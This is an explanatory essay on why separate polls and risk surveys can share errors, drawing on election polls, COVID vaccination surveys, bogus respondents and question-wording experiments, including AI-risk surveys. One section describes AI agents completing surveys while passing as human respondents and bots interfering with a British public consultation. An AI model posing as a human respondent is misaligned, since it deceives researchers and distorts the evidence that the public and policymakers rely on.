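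That probably explains little of what happened in Australia. In The Conversation's *How can Australia reduce the risk of another systemic polling failure*, the chair of the official inquiry lists past vote among the variables that pollsters might experiment with in future. The inquiry found that the polls had too many graduates and politically engaged people. It could not rule out herding, but thought that similar weaknesses in the samples might partly explain the agreement (Thomas, 2020, *Inquiry into the Performance of the Opinion Polls*). Similar weaknesses explain well why all the polls were wrong in the same direction, but not why their spread was below sampling error, since independent samples from the same skewed pool would still scatter. The pollsters withheld the data that might have settled whether herding occurred.

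Investigators could examine the British polls of 2015 more closely because the pollsters handed over their raw data. The polls had shown a dead heat, but the Conservatives won by 6.6 points. Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, blamed unrepresentative samples for most of the error. They tested for herding by checking whether the spread between polls had shrunk during the campaign by more than the growing sample sizes would explain. They rejected the spread expected from simple random samples as a baseline, because the pollsters' weighting might reduce the natural spread. The variance fell by half, but with so few polls the trend was not statistically significant.

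Sturgis and colleagues also recalculated the final polls. Five firms had changed their methods during the campaign, but reversing these changes increased the variation between polls by less than 10%. It would have had to double to match the variation in the early polls. Giving every firm the same weights, based on age, sex, region and past vote, had a much larger effect, with results ranging from a four-point Labour lead to a two-point Conservative lead. They concluded that herding may have contributed to the consensus but that deliberate collusion was unlikely. They add that herding towards the average of other polls could not have caused the miss on its own, because pollsters with unbiased results would have herded towards the right answer.

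A similar analysis in the United States suggested the opposite. In the battleground states of 2024, the standard deviation of the polls' margins fell to 2.3 points, from 3.3 in 2020. Sampling error alone would produce about 3.2 for samples of 1,000. When Pasek and colleagues applied common weights to different firms' raw data, including one for the 2020 vote, the spread was about as narrow as in the published polls. They also reasoned that a pollster who copied others would be closer to the previous week's polls than to the following week's, and only one firm was significantly closer. More uniform weighting is therefore a likelier explanation for the narrow spread than copying. However, firms that all weight to the same target will all be wrong if the target is wrong.

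Polls that are suspiciously close to each other can still be accurate. Armarium Interreta notes that Australian polls were also too close together in 2016, when they had no systematic error.

With only two surveys, a test for suspiciously close agreement has almost no power. Two independent polls of 1,000 people will come within a percentage point of each other about a third of the time. If each poll measures a change between two years, using a fresh sample each year, the two changes will be within a point of each other about a quarter of the time. So if two surveys both find a ten-point rise in concern, the match is not close enough to be suspicious.

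### Estimating the correlation between two risk surveys

Risk surveys can't be checked against a true result, as polls can be checked against an election, so *r* has to be estimated another way. It can't be estimated from the gap between the two surveys' results, because subtracting one from the other cancels any error they share. The gap is the same whether they share an error of ten points or none. Comparing how the surveys move over many years doesn't help much either, because a real trend would also make them rise together.

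Sampling error is the known part of the error. If each survey polls 1,000 new people in each of two years, it gives each measured change a typical error of about 2.2 percentage points. The table adds a shared error of various sizes, assuming that the surveys have no other errors of their own.

| Typical shared error in the change | *r*, with 1,000 respondents a year | Two surveys are worth | *r*, with 4,000 respondents a year | Two surveys are worth |
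|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.17 | 1.71 | 0.44 | 1.38 |
| 2 points | 0.44 | 1.38 | 0.76 | 1.14 |
| 3 points | 0.64 | 1.22 | 0.88 | 1.06 |

Larger samples make each survey more accurate, but they also make the second survey more redundant, because more of the remaining error is shared.

The size of the shared error is hard to estimate, but comparing both surveys' respondents with known facts about the population gives some evidence. The British inquiry did this and found that most of the polls contained too many people who had voted in the previous election. If two risk surveys both have too many graduates, they probably share an error on any question that graduates answer differently. An imbalance matters less if the missing people would have answered much like those who replaced them. Three of the British polls had too few people aged 75 and over, but this barely affected their results,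 because the Conservative lead was 21 points in that group and 22 points among people slightly younger. These comparisons also can't detect when the attitude itself affects who responds, for example if anxious people are keener to answer surveys about risk.

Election polls suggest a starting value of perhaps 0.35 to 0.55, but the analogy is loose. Much of their shared error comes from predicting who will vote, which a risk survey doesn't have to do. Those values also describe errors in levels, and a constant bias cancels out of a change, although shifts in who answered did create false swings during the 2012 US campaign. Other differences point to a higher value for risk surveys. People know what voting for a candidate means, while "concerned about AI" leaves more room for wording to bias two surveys in the same direction. Pollsters also learn about their mistakes on election night and have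 good reason to correct them, but people who run risk surveys have no such check.

Someone eventually has to judge how strongly the surveys' errors are correlated. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) ran experiments on how people estimate correlations. Asking for the correlation directly gave less variable answers than deriving it from other judgements, and averaging one person's estimates from several methods could improve them. Both techniques are useful, but they can't replace missing information about the shared error.

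A cautious analyst might estimate that *r* is between 0.2 and 0.7. Twenty surveys would then be equivalent to between 4.2 and 1.4 independent ones, and two surveys to between 1.67 and 1.18. The second survey would shrink the margin of error by 8% to 23%, compared with 29% if the two were independent.

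## Who answers: bias that different samples share

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States can be checked against an official count, which is rare outside elections. In early 2021 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was compiling vaccination records from state and local offices, while several survey organisations asked adults whether they had had a dose. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three of these surveys with the CDC's figures.

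The two largest vaccination surveys roughly agreed. Delphi–Facebook, a project of Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 in each wave. They recruited people from different lists and asked almost the same question. In May 2021, Delphi–Facebook estimated that 70% of adults had received at least one vaccine dose, and Household Pulse estimated about 67%. Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’* reports that the true figure, according to the CDC, was 53%.

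A much smaller survey by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per wave, came far closer. Its 95% interval contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, although by mid-May it was also off by 4.2 points. Delphi–Facebook's margin of sampling error was only about a quarter of a point, so chance can't explain its 17-point error. The CDC's records may have been incomplete, but even if its count was off by 5%, the two large surveys were still at least 14 and 11 points too high.

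### Who was missing

The table compares the three surveys. The percentages come from late March 2021 and show each group's share of the sample before and after weighting.

| | Delphi–Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People it could invite | Active Facebook users | Households with a mobile number or email address on file (about 81% of those on the Census list) | Members of a panel that Ipsos recruits by post from a national address list |
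| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, region, education, race, income, urban or rural area, sometimes party |
| No education beyond high school (39% of adults) | 19%, then 21% | 14%, then 39% | 35%, then 39% |
| Four-year degree or more (30% of adults) | 45%, then 43% | 55%, then 30% | 36%, then 31% |
| Black adults (12% of adults) | 6%, then 6% | 7%, then 11% | 10%, then 12% |
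| Error in May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

Both large surveys had far too many graduates, who were more likely to be vaccinated. In Household Pulse's data for late March, 67% of people with a postgraduate degree had had a dose, compared with 39% of those who had not studied beyond high school. At those vaccination rates, the education mix of Delphi–Facebook's respondents would account for only about 3 of the 11 points by which it overestimated uptake that month. Household Pulse corrected for both education and race and was still 14 points too high.

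Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only Delphi–Facebook's variables, age and gender, the vaccination estimate rose by one point and was only 2 points too high. Ipsos also gives tablets to panel members who have no internet at home. The 21 such people in that wave had a vaccination rate 24 points lower than the rest, but leaving them out would have raised the estimate by only half a point.

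That leaves other differences between the people who answered and those who didn't, such as political party and living in a rural area. Neither large survey weighted for these, and neither asked about party. Some of the gap might also come from question wording, because Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had had the vaccine and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. A small sample doesn't by itself protect against error. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online polls that Bradley and colleagues looked at also missed the CDC's figure.

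### How a tiny correlation becomes a large error

Bradley and colleagues analyse the errors with an equation that one of them, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, had published in 2018:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × *σ*.

Here *N* is the size of the population and *n* is the number of people who answer. The standard deviation *σ* measures how much the population varies, and for a yes-or-no question it is at most 0.5. The correlation *ρ* is between whether people answer the survey and what their answer would be, taken across the whole population. It is positive if vaccinated people are more likely to take part.

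The United States had about 255 million adults. Weighting made Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses worth about 172,000 equally weighted ones, so the square root comes to about 38. A correlation of 0.009 is then enough to produce the whole error:

0.009 × 38.4 × 0.5 = 0.17, or 17 percentage points.

A correlation of 0.009 would normally count as no relationship, but it is this small here because almost nobody took part. Ignoring the weights, a result of 70% means that about 175,000 of the country's 135 million vaccinated adults answered (13 in every 10,000), along with 75,000 of its 120 million unvaccinated adults (6 in every 10,000). Vaccinated people were therefore about twice as likely to answer, even though knowing that someone was vaccinated would hardly have helped predict whether they had answered.

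Random sampling works by keeping *ρ* very close to zero. In a simple random sample, *ρ* is typically about 1/√*N*, or 0.00006 for American adults. Delphi–Facebook's *ρ* was more than 140 times that.

Bradley and colleagues also express the damage as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. A random sample of *m* people has a typical error of *σ*/√*m*. With *σ* = 0.5, setting this equal to Delphi–Facebook's error of 0.17 gives *m* = (0.5/0.17)², or about 9. Their figure for Delphi–Facebook in April 2021 is also below 10, a reduction of 99.99% from the actual sample size. For Household Pulse in May, the same calculation gives about 13. Averaging the two surveys would have left an error of 15.5 points, about what one might expect from a random sample of ten people.

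### Different lists, same filter

*Nonresponse bias* arises because people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Two surveys can share this bias even if they have no respondents in common. One survey drew its sample from Facebook's users and the other from the Census Bureau's addresses, but people could answer either one only if they were online, noticed the invitation and cared enough to reply. People who trust institutions, or who follow news about the pandemic, were probably more likely both to respond and to get vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues could not establish which traits caused most of the bias.

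A simple formula shows why the choice of list may make so little difference. Suppose a share *p* of the population holds some view, and people who hold it are *k* times as likely to answer as people who don't. The survey will then report

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

If 40% of the population worries about AI and worried people are 1.5 times as likely as everyone else to answer, the survey will report 50%. The overall response rate doesn't affect this result. One organisation might get answers from 15% of worried people and 10% of everyone else, and another from 1.5% and 1%. Both would report 50%, which is ten points too high. In the vaccination surveys, this ratio, *k*, was about 2.1 for Delphi–Facebook and 1.8 for Household Pulse.

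Two surveys may share an error on some questions but not others. Delphi–Facebook and Household Pulse agreed fairly well on how many people had been vaccinated but disagreed on how many unvaccinated people were willing to be. In late March, Delphi–Facebook's estimates of willingness were 8.5 points lower in the average state. Part of the reason may be that its sample had too few people from racial minorities, who tended to be less vaccinated but more willing. A close match on one question is therefore weak evidence that the samples are good in general.

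The best second survey is one that recruits people in a different way from the first. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys on AI, all of which use probability samples. Four question members of online panels who were recruited at random, mostly by post. The fifth, by Quinnipiac University, calls randomly generated phone numbers. The four panels may be biased in the same way, because their members have all agreed to join a panel and keep answering. The Quinnipiac poll doesn't require this, so it is a somewhat better check on any one of the panels than another panel would be, though it still reaches only people who are willing to answer a pollster's call.

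### Putting a number on the people who did not answer

A margin of error normally covers sampling error alone. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, propose a *total margin of error* that also includes the largest bias that nonresponse could have caused. If *R* is the response rate and nothing is known about the people who didn't respond, it is

½ × √(*R*² / *n* + (1 − *R*)²).

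Dominitz and Manski's example is a poll of 1,532 registered voters by the *New York Times* and Siena College in the summer of 2024. Interviewers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, so only about 1.4% took part. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the other 98.6%, they estimate his support at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points, so the poll alone provides almost no information about which candidate voters preferred.

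The conventional margin is a 95% interval, while the total margin is the square root of the largest possible average squared error. Measured the second way, sampling error alone would be 1.3 points instead of 2.5, so the contrast is even greater than it looks.

Assumptions about the people who didn't answer narrow the range. If Trump's support among them was between 30% and 70%, the total margin falls to 19.7 points. If his support among them was zero to ten points lower than among respondents, the estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. The poll can't show which assumption is right. Weighting also relies on an assumption, that people who answer resemble those who don't within each group, such as women under 30 without a degree. That assumption failed badly in the Household Pulse survey.

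49.3 points is far too large as a prediction of a poll's usual error. An error that large would require every voter who didn't respond to support the same candidate, and election polls typically miss by only a few points. Pollsters can cite that record to justify a narrower assumption, but people who run surveys on AI risk have no such record.

Dominitz and Manski cite a Pew Research Center survey with a cumulative response rate of 4%. If an analyst assumes that nonrespondents differ from respondents by at most five points in either direction, nonresponse could bias the result by up to 4.8 points, more than the 3.1-point sampling margin for 1,000 people. A second survey with the same response rate and the same result would reduce the sampling error but not the possible 4.8-point bias.

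### Careless and false answers

Opt-in panels also attract some people who sign up for the rewards and don't answer truthfully. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts a December 2023 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, which reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The result made international news.

A month later, Pew researchers put the same question, word for word, to a panel recruited at random by post. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% of adults under 30 on the panel agreed, compared with 20% in the opt-in poll, and that 23% opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, compared with 48%. In an earlier experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

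False answers distort results most when the true figure is small. If 3% of young adults really hold a view, but about 18% of the sample agrees with everything, the result will be 20%. The same 18% would raise a true figure of 50% to 59%. That error is proportionally much smaller, but still large enough to mislead anyone who asks a yes-or-no question about whether people are worried about AI.

Pew's most detailed study of bogus respondents surveyed 11,114 people from opt-in samples in November 2024. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that 18% failed at least one of four trap questions. For example, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social network Pew had made up. Respondents also favoured whichever answer came first on the screen, by an average of seven points across 13 questions. Removing the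 people who failed the trap questions reduced this advantage to three points.

These errors can skew separate panels in the same direction. Respondents who said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions claimed to have voted for Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points. In an earlier Pew study, similar respondents in three opt-in samples claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020, by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suspects that many such respondents name whoever won. Anyone comparing the three earlier samples could have mistaken the shared error for confirmation.

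Cleaning the data can make a result less accurate. Before screening, Trump and Harris were tied in Mercer's sample, close to the actual result, in which Trump led narrowly. Removing people who failed the trap questions put Harris three points ahead, because the false answers had been offsetting a surplus of genuine Harris voters. Another method, which kept only the 36% of respondents whom Pew could match to a voter file, raised the share who said "yes" to nearly everything from 7% to 12%. Many of the people it removed were honest respondents who didn't want to give their name and address.

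Bogus respondents were a problem before AI chatbots. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) found that they could move approval ratings by several points. The problem may be getting worse. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites an audit in which the share of usable responses in some commercial panels fell from about 75% to 10% between 2021 and 2024.

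False answers can also create a trend. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, announced a "quiet revival" of churchgoing in England and Wales. Its report claimed that monthly attendance had risen from 8% of adults in 2018 to 12%, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. Among people aged 18 to 24 it had apparently risen from 4% to 16%, Fowle recounts in *Premier Christianity*. The figures came from YouGov surveys of 19,101 people in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024, Lamb reported for CNN. With samples that large, the margin of sampling error for the overall rise was only about 0.7 points.

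YouGov announced in spring 2026 that some of the 2024 responses appeared to be fraudulent, and the Bible Society withdrew the report. If attendance had not changed, false claims of churchgoing from about 4% of the 2024 sample would have produced the overall rise. By contrast, the British Social Attitudes survey, which the research institute NatCen runs using random sampling, showed that 26% of Christians under 35 attended monthly, down from an average of 36% in the three years before the pandemic. The sociologist David Voas, quoted in Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026), said that experts had been warning the society about bogus respondents for most of a year.

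### Answers written by AI

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published a study showing that an AI agent could complete a survey and pass for a human respondent. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) quotes him calling for new polling methods that verify that respondents are real people.

Researchers dispute how often AI systems answer surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, an AI agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that operates inside a commercial panel without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that panel companies' checks on accounts and devices would make the third much harder. One author works for the panel company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

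The largest count so far also comes from Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint in which researchers tested about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and found that fewer than 1% were probably not written by a human. At a 13th company, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. The researchers blamed scripted bots rather than chatbots because the flagged answers were poor, while chatbots did better than humans on nearly all of their measures.

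The result is reassuring, but it probably comes from better samples than most companies provide, because the participants had high approval ratings from earlier studies. Outside researchers also can't test the detection tool. In Prolific's own trial, the tool caught all 125 responses by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 by humans. A trial of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of 2%, so the true share of machine answers at the 12 companies could be close to zero. If the tool misses a new kind of AI agent, however, that agent's answers would be counted as human.

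People who use chatbots to write their answers are easier to find. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in writing-heavy crowd-work tasks. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) identified 49 answers that appeared to be AI-generated in two surveys of professionals about software work. In the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), asking people not to use AI had less effect than some other factors. Most questions about risk only require ticking a box, so people have less reason to ask a chatbot for help.

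AI-generated answers could introduce the same error into separate surveys, because the same few models are available to respondents everywhere. Careless respondents in different panels, by contrast, may make different mistakes. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared AI-generated answers with answers people had written before ChatGPT existed, and found the AI answers more alike and more positive. Two surveys with separate panels could therefore both be partly measuring the output of the same model.

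The size of the error depends on the share of answers that come from chatbots. Suppose that half of the public is very concerned about some risk, but a chatbot would choose "very concerned" 90% of the time. If chatbots supply 1% of the answers in each of two surveys, both results will be 0.4 points too high. If they supply 16%, the share found on Mechanical Turk, both will be 6.4 points too high. If the chatbot chose "very concerned" less often than the public, both results would be too low.

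Some people fake answers to influence policy rather than to earn money. *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026) describes automated interference in a British public consultation on disposable vapes. The researchers who found it call it the first documented case of its kind. Anyone could respond to the consultation, so it was an easier target than a survey panel. Mercer considers panels that recruit offline by random sampling generally immune to bogus respondents, because nobody can volunteer to join. Members of these panels could still ask a chatbot what to write.

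## How question wording can create or hide agreement

Two surveys can agree only because of how they word the question, even if both reach the right people and get honest answers. If both ask how worried people are about "the dangers of AI", the word "dangers" may raise the figure in both. A second survey with different wording avoids that problem but may measure a different attitude. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, cite a British survey from May 2023 in which 64% of adults thought robotics and AI would cause a net loss of jobs, 22% worried about their own future career and 14% worried about their current job. A headline could describe any of these three figures as concern about AI and work.

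Two surveys can show the same trend because they share a question whose wording distorts both results, or because they ask about separate attitudes that happened to move together. The most useful pair of questions therefore has little wording in common but identifies the same people as concerned. A researcher can check this by asking one group both questions, a few weeks apart, and seeing whether those who express concern the first time also do so the second time.

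Wording can also hide agreement. Two surveys of the same public may report levels 20 points apart, even if people's views haven't changed, because one survey offers an extra answer option.

### Separating wording from everything else

In a *split-sample experiment*, researchers randomly split a survey's respondents in half and give each half a different version of a question. The halves otherwise differ only by chance, so a gap between their answers that is too large to be chance comes from the wording. With 500 people in each half and answers near 50%, the margin of error for the gap is about 6.2 percentage points, so an ordinary survey of 1,000 people can detect only fairly large effects.

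Comparing separate surveys is a poor way to measure the effect of question wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard book talk how likely unimpeded AI development was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. The attendees' estimates were much higher than those of AI researchers who had answered a similar question. But the two surveys differed in both audience and wording, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from each.

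The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran the classic split-sample experiments in American surveys of the 1970s and collected them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Several of their results apply to questions about risk.

### The answers on offer

Schuman and Presser found that when interviewers explicitly offered a middle answer, such as leaving a law as it is, the share of respondents who chose it typically rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. The balance between the two sides usually changed little among the remaining respondents.

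*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics in which 28% of British adults said that AI had more risks than benefits, 14% said the opposite and 43% said that the two were equal. In another British survey, from October 2023, 48% thought the risks were greater and 38% the benefits, which leaves at most 14% for any other answer. Someone who compared only the 28% with the 48% might think that pessimism had risen by 20 points. A middle option probably explains part of the gap but not all of it, because pessimists outnumbered optimists by two to one in the first survey and by only about 1.3 to one in the second.

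Fixed lists of answers have an even larger effect. Schuman and Presser asked people what was the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of answers, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% gave that answer when they had to use their own words. A list reminds people of things they care about but wouldn't have mentioned, and it discourages answers that aren't on it. If two surveys both left AI off their lists of risks, they would agree that hardly anyone was worried about it.

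For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked roughly 1,500 British adults in the summer of 2024 an open question about what might cause human extinction, and 9% named AI. That figure shows how many people think of AI unprompted. The share who would call it a plausible cause if asked directly is probably much higher. Rethink Priorities doesn't treat either format as better, since the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. The format matters for trends, though, because a year of heavy news coverage could raise the share who mention AI even if nobody thinks extinction has become more likely.

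Agree-disagree questions can also mislead because some people agree with almost any statement. Schuman and Presser gave one random group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 59.6% agreed. Another group read the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame, and 56.8% agreed. Because the groups differed only by chance, at least 16% of people would apparently have agreed with both statements. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) suggests that such answers may come from distraction, lack of interest or unwillingness to make an effort, all of which can affect more than one survey.

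Two agree-disagree surveys are better evidence of a shared view if people have to agree with a statement in one and disagree with a statement in the other to express it. In October 2022, 71% of respondents to an international survey disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed". In June 2023, 64% of people over 16 in Britain agreed that the government should make new rules to prevent job losses from AI. A habit of agreeing would have lowered the first figure and raised the second, so it can't explain why both show support for regulation. If both statements had favoured regulation, the habit could have raised both figures. The American survey behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) included reversed versions of some questions, such as whether people support or oppose regulation that slows AI down, but concerns about length kept its designers from varying the wording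 systematically.

The last choice is whether to ask people to rank risks or rate each one separately. Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick compared the two formats in *The Measurement of Values in Surveys* (1985), using split-sample data from the 1980 General Social Survey on the qualities people want in children. The overall order of the qualities was similar in both formats, but the relationships among people's preferences differed.

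For trends, the main difference between ratings and rankings is that every risk can rise at once in a rating, while in a ranking one risk can rise only if another falls. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers to rate eleven worrying scenarios, and at least 71% thought that each of the top five deserved substantial or extreme concern. For a ranking, suppose that 40% of people call AI a serious risk in both years, while the share who say this about cyberattacks falls from 50% to 30%. AI moves from second place to first although concern about it has not grown. If AI rises in two rankings, falling concern about other risks could explain both results, but a rise in both a rating and a ranking rules out this explanation.

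### Definitions, tasks and occupations

Surveys about unfamiliar subjects often begin with a definition, and changing the definition doesn't always change the answers. Grace and colleagues defined "AI safety research" and gave four examples of it, such as making machine learning easier to interpret. A random group of respondents also saw a fifth example, about reducing bias in AI models. The extra example might have made the field seem more relevant to everyday problems, but it had no detectable effect on how highly the 1,329 respondents thought society should prioritise the research.

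A different change in the same survey moved the answers by decades. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some respondents read a definition of "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others read a definition of "full automation of labour", which arrives once machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. AI Impacts told both groups to consider whether this was feasible, not whether it would happen in practice. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

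The 69-year gap is hard to defend as a considered opinion. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The survey organisers assigned the questions at random, which rules out a difference between the 1,714 people who answered about tasks and the 774 who answered about occupations as the explanation. Gaps of more than 60 years also appeared in 2016 and 2022.

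The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the words "task" and "occupation", because the two questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate could easily lead people to give a later date. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people read "occupations" as including physical work, or imagined employers adopting the machines despite being instructed not to. They don't know which explanation is right.

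The form of the answer also affected the results. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10 years, 20 years or a third period, usually 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put a 50% chance at 17 years and the second group's put it at 34. Both kinds of answer describe points on the same probability curve, so a person with settled views would give matching answers in both formats.

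### Very small probabilities

Wording effects are largest when people estimate the probability of a very unlikely event. The Forecasting Research Institute showed this in a follow-up to its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the result in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

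The institute first asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. It then showed members of the same group ten examples of known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time it asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

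| | Percentage question | 1-in-X question, after examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The examples and the form of the answer both changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The same people also answered both versions, unlike in a split-sample experiment, and some may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answer was too high. But such a hint seems unlikely to account for a factor of 750,000.

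Karger's explanation is that people who give a low number often don't distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may write 1% on a percentage scale and one in a million on a "1 in X" scale. Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

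The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. When the institute repeated the exercise without the smallest examples, several people chose the lowest number still shown. They may have been copying the scale, or they may have meant that extinction was less likely than anything else on the list. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also warns that comparing a danger with an unrelated one, such as lightning, may not give people a more accurate idea of it. A fairer test would ask people to estimate rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and see which format produces the most accurate estimates. Karger's colleagues had begun such a study in 2024, with forecasts from only a few hundred people so far.

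The experiment also shows that a shared distortion can look like real agreement. Without the examples, the public's estimate of 5% fell between the 6% that experts gave in the tournament and the 1% from superforecasters, people selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Three different groups seemed to agree that the probability of extinction this century was a few per cent. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the second format on the experts or the superforecasters. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and training with numbers might reduce the effect. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change the answer a hundredfold.

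Percentage questions don't always agree with each other either. In earlier American research by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, far above the 2% from the graduates. AI researchers' answers also varied with the wording. Their median was higher for a question about losing control of AI than for a broader question that logically included it.

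### Whether wording leaves the change intact

People who rely on surveys often accept that question wording affects the level of the responses but argue that it doesn't affect the change over time, because a constant bias cancels out.

Question wording leaves the size of a measured trend unchanged only if it shifts the result by the same amount whatever people think. A middle option doesn't work like that. Suppose the share of people who lean towards calling AI harmful rises from 50% to 60%, and a middle option attracts 40% of the people on each side. A survey without the option shows a rise of ten points, while a survey with it shows a rise of six, from 30% to 36%. Both surveys get the direction right, but they show different sizes for the same change in opinion.

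The researcher surveys allow a test because each one asked about both tasks and occupations. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the original report on the 2016 survey, put the date for occupations about 120 years away, so the year in the table is approximate.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
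| All occupations | about 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023 both dates moved earlier, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. The remaining wait fell by a little over a third in each case, from 38 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations. So the defence holds for that year if the reader compares proportions instead of years.

The two questions did not show the same trend from 2016 to 2022. The forecast date for tasks barely moved, while the date for occupations shifted later by nearly 30 years. The earlier surveys were much smaller, so sampling error may explain some of this. Even so, someone who saw only the occupations question would have concluded that AI researchers were becoming more cautious, while someone who saw only the tasks question would have concluded that their views had not changed.

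The defence also assumes that the organisation keeps everything about the question the same. Grace and colleagues split respondents equally between the two answer formats and gave both equal weight. If one year's survey had used only the format that produced 34 years, and the next year's only the one that produced 17, the forecast would have halved even if no one had changed their mind.

To test the defence directly, an organisation has to run both versions of a question in both years and compare the two changes, which takes a large sample. With 1,000 respondents a year, split into halves of 500, the margin of error for the difference between the changes is about 8.8 points. Reducing it to three points would take more than 8,500 respondents a year. A report that two wordings showed "no significant difference in trend" may therefore mean only that the survey was too small to find one.

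Asking for percentages can also hide changes in estimates near zero. People who already answer 1% have little room to go lower unless they think of using decimals, so their real estimate could fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million and the survey would record no change. If the format instead multiplied everyone's estimate by the same factor, a doubling would still show up as a doubling.

### When "AI" comes to mean something else

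People can come to understand a survey question differently even when its wording stays the same. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans which applications used "AI", "robots" or both, and the choice of term made little difference to the answers. Dreksler, Law and colleagues, who report this result, expect the association between AI and robots to shift as people get used to tools like ChatGPT.

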